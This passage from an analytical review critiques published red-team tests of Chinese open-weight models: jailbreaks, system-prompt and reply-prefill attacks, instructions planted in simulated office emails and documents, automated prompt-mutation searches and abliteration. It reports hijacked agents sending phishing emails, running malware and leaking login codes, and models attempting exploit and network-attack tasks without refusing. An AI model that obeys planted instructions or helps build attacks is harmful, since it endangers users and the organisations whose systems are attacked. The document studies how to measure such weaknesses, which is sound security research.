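The interval therefore runs from about 93% to 100%. It accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling 50 requests from the pool. A different attack or a smaller budget could give a rate far outside it.

Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models". That is fair for Claude and o1, even at the paper's higher figure for o1, but not for Llama, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post. Llama's 96% means that it withstood the attack on two of the 50 requests. If all the models got the same requests, R1 and Llama differed on only those two. When two equally robust models differ on two requests, both differences favor the same model half the time. GPT-4o withstood the attack on seven requests, and seven differences would all favor the same model by chance only once in 64 such comparisons.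 R1 was therefore probably weaker than GPT-4o against this attack, but the test doesn't show whether it was weaker than Llama.

Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, may have damaged R1's safeguards. Its test can't support this, because Cisco did not compare R1 with a similar model trained another way. DeepSeek may instead have put little effort into safety training. *Weakest Link in the Chain*, by Krishna, Galinkin and Rastogi, compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones and found the reasoning models slightly more robust on average. Attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.5% on the others. This is evidence that reasoning does not make models less robust in general, but it does not rule out a problem with DeepSeek's own method.

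### FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test* on 11 May 2026. Its researchers used DeepSeek's official API to ask DeepSeek V4 Pro for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. The researchers then tried three attacks on the model, and each succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases in every subject area.

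| What the attacker must be able to write | Overall ASR | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | 100% | about 15 minutes |
| The user's message and the system prompt | 99.6% | about 45 minutes |
| The user's message, the system prompt and the opening of the model's reply | 99.6% | about 150 minutes |

Who could use each attack depends on the access it needs. Someone typing into another company's chatbot normally controls only the user's message, so they can use only the attack in the top row. A customer of DeepSeek's API, or anyone who runs the weights, can write all three parts.

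The attack in the top row was the most successful. Someone outside FAR.AI had shared it on social media as a jailbreak for the previous version, DeepSeek V3.2, and it worked on V4 Pro without modification. DeepSeek had either not tried to fix this publicly known weakness or had failed to. The test used the official API, so any filters that DeepSeek was running there also failed to stop the attack. DeepSeek could still add a filter to its own service, but it can't fix the copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

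This is better evidence than Cisco's in one respect, because V4 Pro refused every request when the researchers asked directly, and the attacks therefore account for the entire success rate. FAR.AI also reports that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas CAISI found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. FAR.AI gives no figures for this, so it is unclear whether the two findings conflict.

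*Security Stress Test* also leaves out the number of requests, the scorer, the number of tries per request and any comparison model. The percentages allow a guess at the number of requests. If 99.6% is the share of trials that succeeded, one failure would mean 223 to 285 trials, and more failures would mean more trials. Although FAR.AI does not confirm this, five subject areas with 50 requests each and one failure overall would fit all the published figures, since 49 out of 50 is 98% and 249 out of 250 is 99.6%.

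The missing scorer is a bigger problem, because the choice of scorer can determine the result. FAR.AI writes that the jailbroken answers were detailed and capable, which makes a large scoring error unlikely, but outsiders can't check this.

FAR.AI also claims that "low-skill attackers" could bypass the safeguards, but it reports no trial with unskilled people. The claim is easy to believe for the public jailbreak, because using it requires little more than copying. It is less certain for the attack that FAR.AI estimates takes 150 minutes.

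Adding American models to the test would not have produced a fair ranking. The test used a public jailbreak written for a DeepSeek model, and it would probably have worked less well on GPT or Claude even if those models were just as easy to break with prompts written for them.

### Scanner reports on Kimi K2

Automated scanning needs even less work from the tester. Many of garak's probes replay a stored list of prompts, though some adapt to the model. Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar explain in *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs* how a second garak command turns the log of a scan into a report ready to submit to AVID.

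This makes it easy to file reports in bulk. AVID's *Database* has 88 for Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, all dated 20 February 2026 and each covering one probe. Many of the probes have little to do with jailbreaks or hijacking, such as those that test whether the model can reproduce passages from books and news articles or whether it recommends software packages that don't exist. An average over all 88 would therefore mean very little.

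AVID's scores are pass rates, but its reports can make them look like failure rates. On a prompt-injection probe with long prompts, AVID (2026) records 38 passes in 256 trials, a score of 14.8. The column heading is "Passed", so the ASR is 85.2%, but a line above the figures describes them as counts of failures. On a set of jailbreaks collected from the internet, AVID records 100 passes in 256 trials, an ASR of 60.9%.

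Whether a reply counts as a failure depends on the detector. AVID has results from two detectors for the same 127 replies by gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. One looks for the text that the attack is meant to produce, and it passed all 127 replies. The other fails any reply that shows no signs of a refusal, and it passed only 67. The ASR is therefore 0% with the first detector and 47% with the second. Neither detector checks whether the reply would help anyone do harm. The detectors agreed much better on Kimi's replies to a probe that disguises harmful requests, where one passed 3 of 60 replies and the other passed 4.

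Some scores are based on very few trials. Kimi's perfect score on one probe of stored jailbreaks comes from only three trials, according to AVID. By the calculation used for R1, three passes out of three are compatible with a true pass rate as low as 29%. In AVID's results for gpt-oss-20b on the same probe, the model passed all three trials according to one detector and none according to the other.

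An advantage of scans over the Cisco and FAR.AI tests is that anyone can run the same probes on another model. A copy of AVID's entry on the internet jailbreaks for gpt-oss-20b, tested on the same host, lists 100 passes in 256 trials, the same as for Kimi. Measured with this probe and detector, Kimi was no easier to jailbreak than the American model.

### What fixed prompts can show

A fixed prompt that works proves that a weakness exists, and these tests also show that exploiting it takes little money or time. Cisco spent less than $50, and FAR.AI's public jailbreak takes about 15 minutes. This may be enough information for a company deciding whether to offer V4 Pro to customers without further protection.

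A fixed prompt's failure is much weaker evidence than its success, because an attacker who sees one prompt fail can write another. Kimi's three passes were against stored prompts from an earlier automated search, and Xu and colleagues found that such prompts often stop working on a new model.

Fixed prompts are also a poor basis for ranking models, even in large numbers. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a later Cisco study, tested 15 closed American models with 2,006 single prompts each and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR on single prompts, at 2.2%, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest in conversation, at 7.9%. Gemini 3 Pro's ASR was 18% on single prompts and 73% in conversation, while the ASR of another Amazon model, Nova Lite, was about 35 points lower in conversation. The ranking changed with the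 type of test even though the same company ran both. Cisco's 50 requests to R1 and FAR.AI's unknown number to V4 Pro therefore cannot be expected to show whether DeepSeek's models became safer between 2025 and 2026.

Many of these testers also sell protection against the weaknesses they report. Researchers from Robust Intelligence, a security firm that Cisco bought in October 2024, ran the R1 test. Cisco calls the firm foundational to AI Defense, its product for protecting AI systems, and Cisco's post recommends that businesses buy third-party guardrails. SPLX ran more than 3,000 attack scenarios on DeepSeek V3.1 and used the results to compare an ordinary system prompt with its own "Hardened Prompt".

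A company's interest in the results can affect how it presents them. In its headline findings, Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) rates R1 as 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output, four times more toxic than GPT-4o and three times more biased than Claude 3 Opus. Each claim uses a different comparison model, and the ratios leave out the underlying rates. Eleven times as likely could mean 88% against 8%, or 1.1% against 0.1%.

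Cisco's commercial interest does not make its findings false. FAR.AI, a non-profit, found attack success rates as high as Cisco's on a later DeepSeek model. Cisco sells guardrails, so it gains when any model looks unsafe, wherever the model comes from. It has since reported high success rates against American closed models and, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, against open-weight models from several countries. Its commercial interest is therefore a better reason to suspect it of making results sound too alarming than of singling out Chinese developers.

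## Tests by the US and UK government institutes

Cisco and FAR.AI used a few fixed attacks, and FAR.AI did not test a comparison model. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested Chinese and American models side by side and, since 2026, has chosen the attack separately for each model. From September 2025 to July 2026, it published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, one jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute. Only two of those five included jailbreak and hijacking tests.

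| Model | Published | Jailbreaks tested | Hijacking tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | yes | yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | no | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | no | no |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | yes | yes |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | 23 July 2026 | no | no |

### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, writes that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the vendors' services. That can be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, which are open-weight, but the weights of the other three American models are not public.

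NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* contains the two security results that drew the most attention. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the "U.S. reference models". Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely on average than "U.S. frontier models" to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials.

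NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model in both tests, so these are the best results of the three DeepSeek models. If $c$ is the share of malicious requests that a model responds to under the jailbreak, and $\bar{h}$ is its average hijacking rate, the two comparisons are

$$\frac{c_{\text{R1-0528}}}{c_{\text{US}}} = \frac{94\%}{8\%} \approx 12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{R1-0528}}}{\bar{h}_{\text{US}}} = 12.$$

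The jailbreak and hijacking ratios are both about 12 by coincidence. NIST gives both rates for jailbreaks but only the ratio for hijacking. A ratio of 12 could mean 96% against 8% or 12% against 1%. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the American models' average hijacking rate was at most 8.3%.

Press accounts of the full report give some of the underlying rates. According to Ticong, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced none. Neither figure is for R1-0528, but they suggest that the gap was tens of percentage points rather than a large ratio between two tiny rates. A ratio is also an awkward summary of these results, because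 R1's rate for login codes is about 9 times the American one, while V3.1's ratio for phishing is undefined because the American model's rate was zero.

Ticong's jailbreak figures, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models, differ slightly from NIST's, though the gap is very large in both. Ticong's figures may cover a different set of requests, or only the two weaker DeepSeek models.

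It is less certain how much of the gap would remain under another attack. Developers have had time to train against a common jailbreak, and American developers also get direct help from the institutes. OpenAI reports that CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking to get past OpenAI's protections about 50% of the time. CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day. The 8% therefore partly measures how well American companies keep up with known attacks. Keeping up benefits their customers, but the 8% does not show how the models would compare under an attack new to all the developers.

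NIST's announcement also doesn't include how often R1-0528 responded to the same requests without a jailbreak. If the model already responded to many of them, the jailbreak accounts for only part of the 94%.

### What the figures imply about gpt-oss

The most useful comparison for DeepSeek would be gpt-oss, because anyone can download that model too. NIST's announcement gives no separate result for gpt-oss, but its rate can be bounded from the 8% figure. If 8% is a plain average over the four American models, their rates add up to 32%, so gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three answered none. An average over fewer models would lower that limit. If Ticong's range of 5% to 12% covers each American model separately, gpt-oss answered 12% or less.

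An open-weight model can therefore do much better against this jailbreak than DeepSeek's models did, so open release alone can't explain the 94%. This assumes that CAISI included gpt-oss among the reference models in the jailbreak test and ran it without extra filters, neither of which the announcement confirms. The hijacking result doesn't support the same conclusion, because that test compares DeepSeek's models with "frontier" models, which may not include gpt-oss.

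Other evidence makes gpt-oss look less secure. In the AVID scans, as many jailbreaks collected from the internet worked on the smaller gpt-oss-20b as on Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the larger gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but gives no figures. These findings can all be true, since a model may resist one well-known jailbreak and still be vulnerable to many others.

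### The political framing and a reply

NIST's announcement of the 2025 results opens with a political statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who calls the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and says it shows why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI did the work in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to evaluate frontier models from China. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the phrase "adversary AI". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that CAISI had not tested V3.2, which DeepSeek released that week. Others welcomed the report, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes one reaction that it confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese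 models.

Hartford, who makes "uncensored" versions of open models, calls the evaluation a political hit piece. He accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-tuned American ones, which he attributes to DeepSeek spending less on safety training. He objects to how CAISI chose the comparison and to the conclusions NIST drew from it.

He is wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since the test included gpt-oss. But he is right that adding models such as Llama and Mistral would have helped to separate the effect of open release from the effect of DeepSeek's training. He also objects to private benchmarks because outsiders can't reproduce the results. That is a real drawback, but developers can't train on a private benchmark.

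Hartford mainly argues that weights running on a user's own computer send no data anywhere. This addresses the fear of spying but not the hijacking result, because an agent with access to e-mail can send data out whenever it obeys a planted instruction, wherever the model runs.

The political framing is a good reason to check CAISI's comparison method, but it is not evidence that the measurements are wrong. CAISI published several results favourable to GLM-5.2, the next Chinese model it tested for security.

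### GLM-5.2 under hijacking attacks

CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July. It tested for hijacking with HijackEval, its own private benchmark. The model works as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI plants an attack in this material and checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's task, in part or in full.

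The first experiment used the 31 public attack texts. Four attacker tasks and three places to plant the text (an email, a calendar event or a document) made 12 combinations. For each model and combination, CAISI chose the best text on a development set, then measured its success rate on a separate test set.

Testers need the second set because the best of many noisy results is usually inflated by luck. Suppose all 31 texts have a true success rate of 10%, and a tester tries each on 20 scenarios. There is about a 75% chance that at least one text will succeed in five or more, an apparent rate of at least 25%. On new scenarios, the same text would succeed only about 10% of the time.

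Choosing the attack separately for each model also removes a weakness of the 2025 jailbreak test. If an American developer has trained its model against one well-known attack, CAISI can use another that works better on that model.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but CAISI doesn't give the number of test scenarios, which is needed to calculate an upper limit on the true success rate. With one scenario for each of the 12 combinations, the limit would be about 26%, by the same calculation that gave R1's interval. With ten for each, it would be about 3%.

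The second experiment used an automated red-teaming system, a program that searches for strong attacks tailored to each model. It tested one candidate attack per iteration, and CAISI recorded the success rate of the best one. Because chance affects how soon a search finds a strong attack, CAISI ran the search five times on each model and reported the median and the middle half of the results. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more iterations than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

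This second result, from the automated search, is better evidence of how GLM-5.2 would fare against a determined attacker. CAISI's earlier experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown that results from old attacks can be misleading. But the search on GLM-5.2 covered only one attacker task and one place to plant the attack, and with five runs per model, small differences between the curves mean little. CAISI has also worked with the UK institute and the company Gray Swan on a public competition in hijacking agents.

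Results were worse in a test with other tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, compares GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same agent tasks, 40 of which contained planted instructions. GLM-5.2 fully refused 22.5% of the 40, and the other two each fully refused 15%. These rates can understate resistance, because an agent can also resist an attack by ignoring the planted text and continuing its task. But the researchers also graded the severity of what each agent did, and GLM-5.2 stayed below the level of actionable help in only 55% of cases, compared with 40% for each of the others.

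The remaining 45% is hard to reconcile with CAISI's zero unless the attacks, tasks or scoring were very different. CAISI's finding of no hijackings therefore covers only 31 public texts in its simulated office and should not be generalized to all planted instructions. GLM-5.2 did better than the other Chinese models in both tests, but its lead on full refusal in *K2-Horizon* was three tasks out of 40.

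### GLM-5.2 and harmful requests

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it does not identify the harm, or because a jailbreak succeeds even though the model identifies it. CAISI calls resistance to the first kind of failure "coverage" and measures it separately from robustness to jailbreaks. GLM-5.2's results depended heavily on the subject and on how explicit the request's purpose was.

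The cyber test had 30 single-message requests on subjects such as planning attacks, writing malicious code, sabotage and evading defences. Many cyber tasks are useful to both attackers and defenders, so CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent the requests first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. A grading model decided whether each reply was "fully compliant". GLM-5.2 complied with a low percentage of requests in both conditions.

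CAISI doesn't mention a separate development set for jailbreaks. If it chose the best jailbreak using the same 30 requests on which it reported results, luck would have raised the measured compliance rate. That would strengthen the finding for GLM-5.2, because compliance was low even with this advantage for the attacker.

CAISI measured how detailed the replies were by counting relevant keywords. This is a rough method because a reply can contain the right terms and still be wrong. Jailbreaks tended to lower the count, possibly because elaborate prompts made the replies less focused on the question, or because well-known jailbreak wording triggered more cautious replies.

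The second explanation gets some support from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of many models by an industry consortium. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, but lowered it for three models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Google's Gemma 4 31B. The effect is not limited to GLM-5.2 or to Chinese models. A model that shows it isn't necessarily safe, since FAR.AI's three attacks worked on V4 Pro almost every time. The average over many attacks can be lower than the rate for plain requests even if one of those attacks almost always works.

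In the agentic cyber test, by contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model gets a vulnerable version of the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser and tries to build a working exploit. The score was the average number of messages before the model refused or a filter blocked it, up to a limit of 300.

This result involves no jailbreak, so it belongs under coverage. Whether it is a failure depends on what the model should do. Security researchers build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model that refused every such task would be useless for this work. But an attacker who doesn't state a malicious purpose gets the same help. CAISI concludes only that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive cyber tasks when the request isn't openly malicious.

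On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but far more often than the American ones, both with and without a public jailbreak. Its answers also contained more relevant detail than the American models' did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how readily the models answer, not how much a would-be attacker would learn. As in the cyber test, jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed.

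Comparing these results with R1-0528's 94% does not show that Chinese models became much safer in ten months, because the two tests used different request sets and different ways of choosing the jailbreak, and the models come from different companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The 2026 assessment allows a better comparison, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 through the same tests, all without added filters. It concluded that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" than the other two against both hijacking and jailbreaks.

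### Filters on one side only

The comparison with American models is harder to interpret, because only the American models (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5) ran with system-level safeguards, including classifiers for particular subjects if the developer used them.

CAISI left the American models' filters on to test each model as people would encounter it. This is the right comparison for a government that wants to know which models make misuse easy, because the public can't use the American models without those filters.

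A person who runs GLM-5.2 to misuse it can edit the weights to remove its refusals, a technique called abliteration, and then needs no jailbreak. CAISI did not test any models altered in this way. Its jailbreak results therefore apply best to people who use an unmodified copy on a server without filters, whether they or someone else hosts it.

Hijacking puts the customer or company using the agent at risk, and a company that hosts GLM-5.2 can add its own filters. Even Hartford advises this, and he suggests Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard. CAISI's results apply to a company that adds no filters. CAISI did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services and warns that results there may differ, especially for security and safeguards.

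The case against the set-up is that it can't show which developer trained its model better. Suppose a model's trained refusals let through a share $w$ of harmful requests, and filters then catch a share $f$ of those. The measured rate is

$$w(1-f).$$

An American model could have a measured rate of 10% because its refusals let through 20% and its filters catch half of that, or because its refusals let through everything and its filters catch 90%. A Chinese model with a measured rate of 40% would be worse trained to refuse than the first model and much better trained than the second.

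The problem is probably greatest in biology, where Concordia AI's guardrails helped DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 most and where CAISI found GLM-5.2 furthest behind the American models. Some of that gap may come from filters, but CAISI's results can't show how much.

Separating training from filters would take a test of each group in both conditions. CAISI ran two of the four:

| | Without system-level safeguards | With them |
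|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models | tested | not tested |
| American closed models | not tested | tested |

CAISI could probably have run the 30 cyber requests on American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, since it used such versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for capability tests in the same assessment. The results would have shown how much of the American advantage comes from training. They might also have helped attackers who found a way past the filters, which would be a reason not to publish them.

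Including an American open-weight model would also have helped. All the American models that CAISI names for these tests are closed, whereas its 2025 evaluation included the open-weight gpt-oss.

### What the other reports tested

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro ten days before FAR.AI published its jailbreaks of the same model. CAISI measured ability and cost, and estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It reported nothing on refusals, jailbreaks or hijacking. CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking also left these out, although it did measure political censorship. CAISI's only published evidence on V4's safeguards comes from its evaluation of GLM-5.2, which included V4 as a comparison model.

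The joint report *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a capability test that also produced a finding about safeguards. The two institutes asked the model to develop exploits and to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either kind of task.

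The institutes did not try to jailbreak or hijack Kimi K3, and they report no set of openly malicious requests like the 30 that CAISI gave GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 refused most of those requests but never refused an exploit task, so Kimi K3's willingness to attack a simulated network doesn't show how it would respond to someone who openly stated a criminal purpose. The report also can't be used to compare Kimi K3's safeguards with those of American models, because the institutes ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards off.

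The tests were also incomplete. The institutes published their report on 23 July, before Moonshot had released the weights, and they say the way the model was hosted limited them to selected cyber tests. They updated the report on 12 August, but it still covers only cyber capabilities.

CAISI has since evaluated GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* dates CAISI's report to late September. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Neither article gives a CAISI result for jailbreaks or hijacking. The Straits Times does report that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive cyber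 tasks set by Irregular, a security research firm, just as GLM-5.2 had refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks.

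## Tests in which the attack adapts to the model

GLM-5.2 withstood every public attack text in CAISI's hijacking tests but did less well against a program that searched for attacks tailored to it. Such a search tests whether someone who can read the model's answers and try again will find a text that works, whereas a fixed attack tests only how the model responds to a particular text.

### What a search measures

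Suppose two testers want the bookseller's chatbot to give away endings. One uses a fixed attack, asking the same disguised question about each of the 50 novels. The other reads the first refusal, disguises the question differently, asks again and keeps whichever version came closest to getting the ending. After 20 rounds the question may look nothing like the original, and it probably works better on this chatbot than on any other.

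A failed search is therefore better evidence of robustness than a failed fixed prompt. But the result depends on the search program as well as the model. It also depends on the number of attempts allowed, because each extra attempt lets the attacker learn from another answer.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, contains a fixed and an adaptive test of the same models. In the fixed test, the researchers placed each model partway through a prepared agent task, at a point where the next step would be harmful. In the adaptive test, a second language model played a malicious user who began with a legitimate task and then pressed for something harmful over many turns. These are the percentages of cases in which the model did the harmful thing:

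| Model | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.6 | 52.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0 | 4.4 |

The eight models look equally safe on the fixed test, but their results differ by up to a factor of twelve on the adaptive test. Some of the difference between the tests may come from their scenarios, since the researchers built the two tests separately. Reflection AI was also testing its competitors, but its own model, Beam, complied in 14.5% of the adaptive cases, more often than five of the eight Chinese models.

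### PromptFuzz-SC on DeepSeek

In *DeepSeek Robustness Against Semantic-Character Dual-Space Mutated Prompt Injection* (2026), Ren, Pan and colleagues ran an automated search against a DeepSeek model whose version they don't name. They call the attack prompt injection, but in this report's terms it is a jailbreak, because the user writes the prompt and wants the harmful answer.

The program PromptFuzz-SC starts from 50 prompts and changes their wording, their characters, or both, depending on the mode. It sends each altered prompt to DeepSeek and scores the reply. Four times in five it picks the kind of change that has worked best so far, and otherwise it picks one at random. When a prompt works, the program may also try close variants of it.

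Ren and colleagues ran each mode with eight budgets, from 25 to 200 queries, and four decoding settings, which combine low or high randomness with a shorter or longer reply limit. The table gives the percentage of queries that succeeded, averaged over the eight budgets.

| Randomness | Reply limit | Wording only | Characters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 256 | 15.2 | 24.8 | 24.2 |
| 0.3 | 512 | 18.1 | 17.7 | 20.2 |
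| 0.7 | 256 | 17.1 | 14.1 | 16.6 |
| 0.7 | 512 | 16.7 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Average | | 16.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

They conclude that the combined method is the strongest overall, with a mean success rate of 18.9% and a peak of 37.5%. It does have the highest average, but it leads in only one of the four settings. Character changes alone and wording changes alone each beat it in two. Without the first row, wording changes would have a slightly higher average than the combined method, at 17.3% against 17.1%.

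Ren and colleagues report the combined method's lead as relative improvements of 12.5% and 5.6%, which are about two percentage points and one in absolute terms. They give no confidence intervals and don't report repeating any run. Their standard deviations describe how much the mean changes between the two reply limits, so they can't show whether a one-point lead is due to chance.

The peaks are even less reliable. Each is the highest of 32 results, so luck probably raised it. Character changes peaked at 37.0% with a budget of 25 queries, where chance alone could move the rate by about 19 percentage points in either direction. The combined method's peak is only half a point higher.

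Ren and colleagues also report that the combined method has the best "stealth" score, which measures how closely the characters of the altered prompt match those of the original. It doesn't measure whether a filter or a human reader would notice the change.

### A rate per query is not a rate per request

The 18.9% is a share of queries, whereas most of the jailbreak rates from earlier tests are shares of requests. If every query had an 18.9% chance of success and no query affected another, the repeated-tries formula would give

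$$1-(1-0.189)^{25} \approx 0.995.$$

An attacker with 25 tries at a request would then succeed 99.5% of the time. A DeepSeek model with a figure near the bottom of the published range could therefore be as easy to break as R1 was in Cisco's test, where the attack succeeded on every request using up to 240 prompts each.

But 99.5% isn't an estimate of DeepSeek's true rate per request, because the queries in this search do affect one another. The program builds new prompts from old ones and looks for more successes close to those it has found, so successes tend to cluster. Some starting prompts are probably also much harder than others.

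With a budget of 200 queries, a 19% success rate means 38 successes, which could all come from one starting prompt or from 38 different ones. The attack could therefore have succeeded with anywhere from 2% to 76% of the 50 starting prompts, and the paper doesn't report the actual share. The budget seems to cover the whole run, so at the smallest budget the program couldn't have tried every starting prompt once.

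The chance of success also varied with the number of queries. With character changes at low randomness and the shorter reply limit, the rate was 37.0% with 25 queries and 15.3% with 200, or about 9 and 31 successes. The larger budget produced more successes even though the reported rate fell by more than half. The rate couldn't have fallen if a request counted as broken after any one success.

The scorer rejects any reply that contains a refusal phrase, consists only of agreement or has fewer than 40 characters, about seven English words. Replies must also be substantive and relevant, but Ren and colleagues don't explain how the scorer's rules test for relevance. A general warning, a harmless summary or a misreading of the garbled text could pass, much as misunderstood translation requests passed keyword matching in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

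Such mistakes do more harm in a search than in a fixed attack, because they distort the count and also affect which prompts are tried next. If the scorer counts a certain kind of evasive reply as a success, the search will favor prompts that produce it.

Ren and colleagues do not report a human check of the successes or a success rate for the unaltered prompts. The lenient scorer probably inflates the per-query rate, while counting every exploratory failure lowers it compared with a per-request rate. Without the replies, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

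### A competition against 13 models

People can also adapt an attack, often more imaginatively than a program. In the competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers, participants tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. After seeing how an agent responded, they could revise the planted text as often as they liked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people, with at least one success against every model.

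Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the competition's full results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Of the 271,588 attempts left after they removed duplicates, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met both conditions in 8.5%. The competition's rates are therefore lower than those from tests that count only the action.

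Three Chinese models took part:

- Kimi K2 Thinking had a success rate of 4.8% per attempt.
- DeepSeek V3.1 was among the least robust by coverage, with at least one successful attack in every scenario it faced.
- Qwen3 VL 235B, a version of Qwen that also reads images, was the most vulnerable of all the models when the organisers later replayed successful attacks.

DeepSeek and Qwen had lower per-attempt rates than Gemini 2.5 Pro but higher rates than the Claude and GPT models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of the 13 models, at 8.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%.

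These rates are also per attempt, but this paper reports the share of scenarios broken as well. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. They made about 12,000 attempts against it, roughly 320 per scenario if they were evenly spread. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of the scenarios would have been broken. The actual share was less than half of that, probably because a few easy scenarios produced most of the successes. The independence formula would have been badly wrong here even with a rate based on thousands of attempts, so there is little reason to trust it for PromptFuzz-SC.

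The competition avoids the main problem with CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 and American models, in which only the American models had filters. Gray Swan asked providers to switch off their filters, so the results are closer to a comparison of what the developers had trained into the models. The Claude and GPT models still did much better than the Chinese ones. But the model with the highest attack success rate per attempt was American, so the American models were not all more robust than the Chinese ones.

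Test conditions differed between models. DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking can't read images, so they were tested on only 29 scenarios, which excluded those where an agent operates a computer screen. Gemini did worst in the excluded scenarios, and without them it would have been the most vulnerable model by a much smaller margin. Most models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but Kimi K2 Thinking ran with it on.

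The models also did not face the same attackers, because participants chose which models to attack. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Gray Swan hid the models' names, and most models drew a similar number of participants (130 to 160), so differences in attention are less likely to explain the large gaps between models, though they could still explain small ones.

Anthropic proposed the competition, and OpenAI, Meta and Amazon helped design the scenarios. No Chinese developer is among the named partners. Some companies therefore had more influence over the test than others, but a program checked the agent's actions in most scenarios, which left little room for favouritism in scoring.

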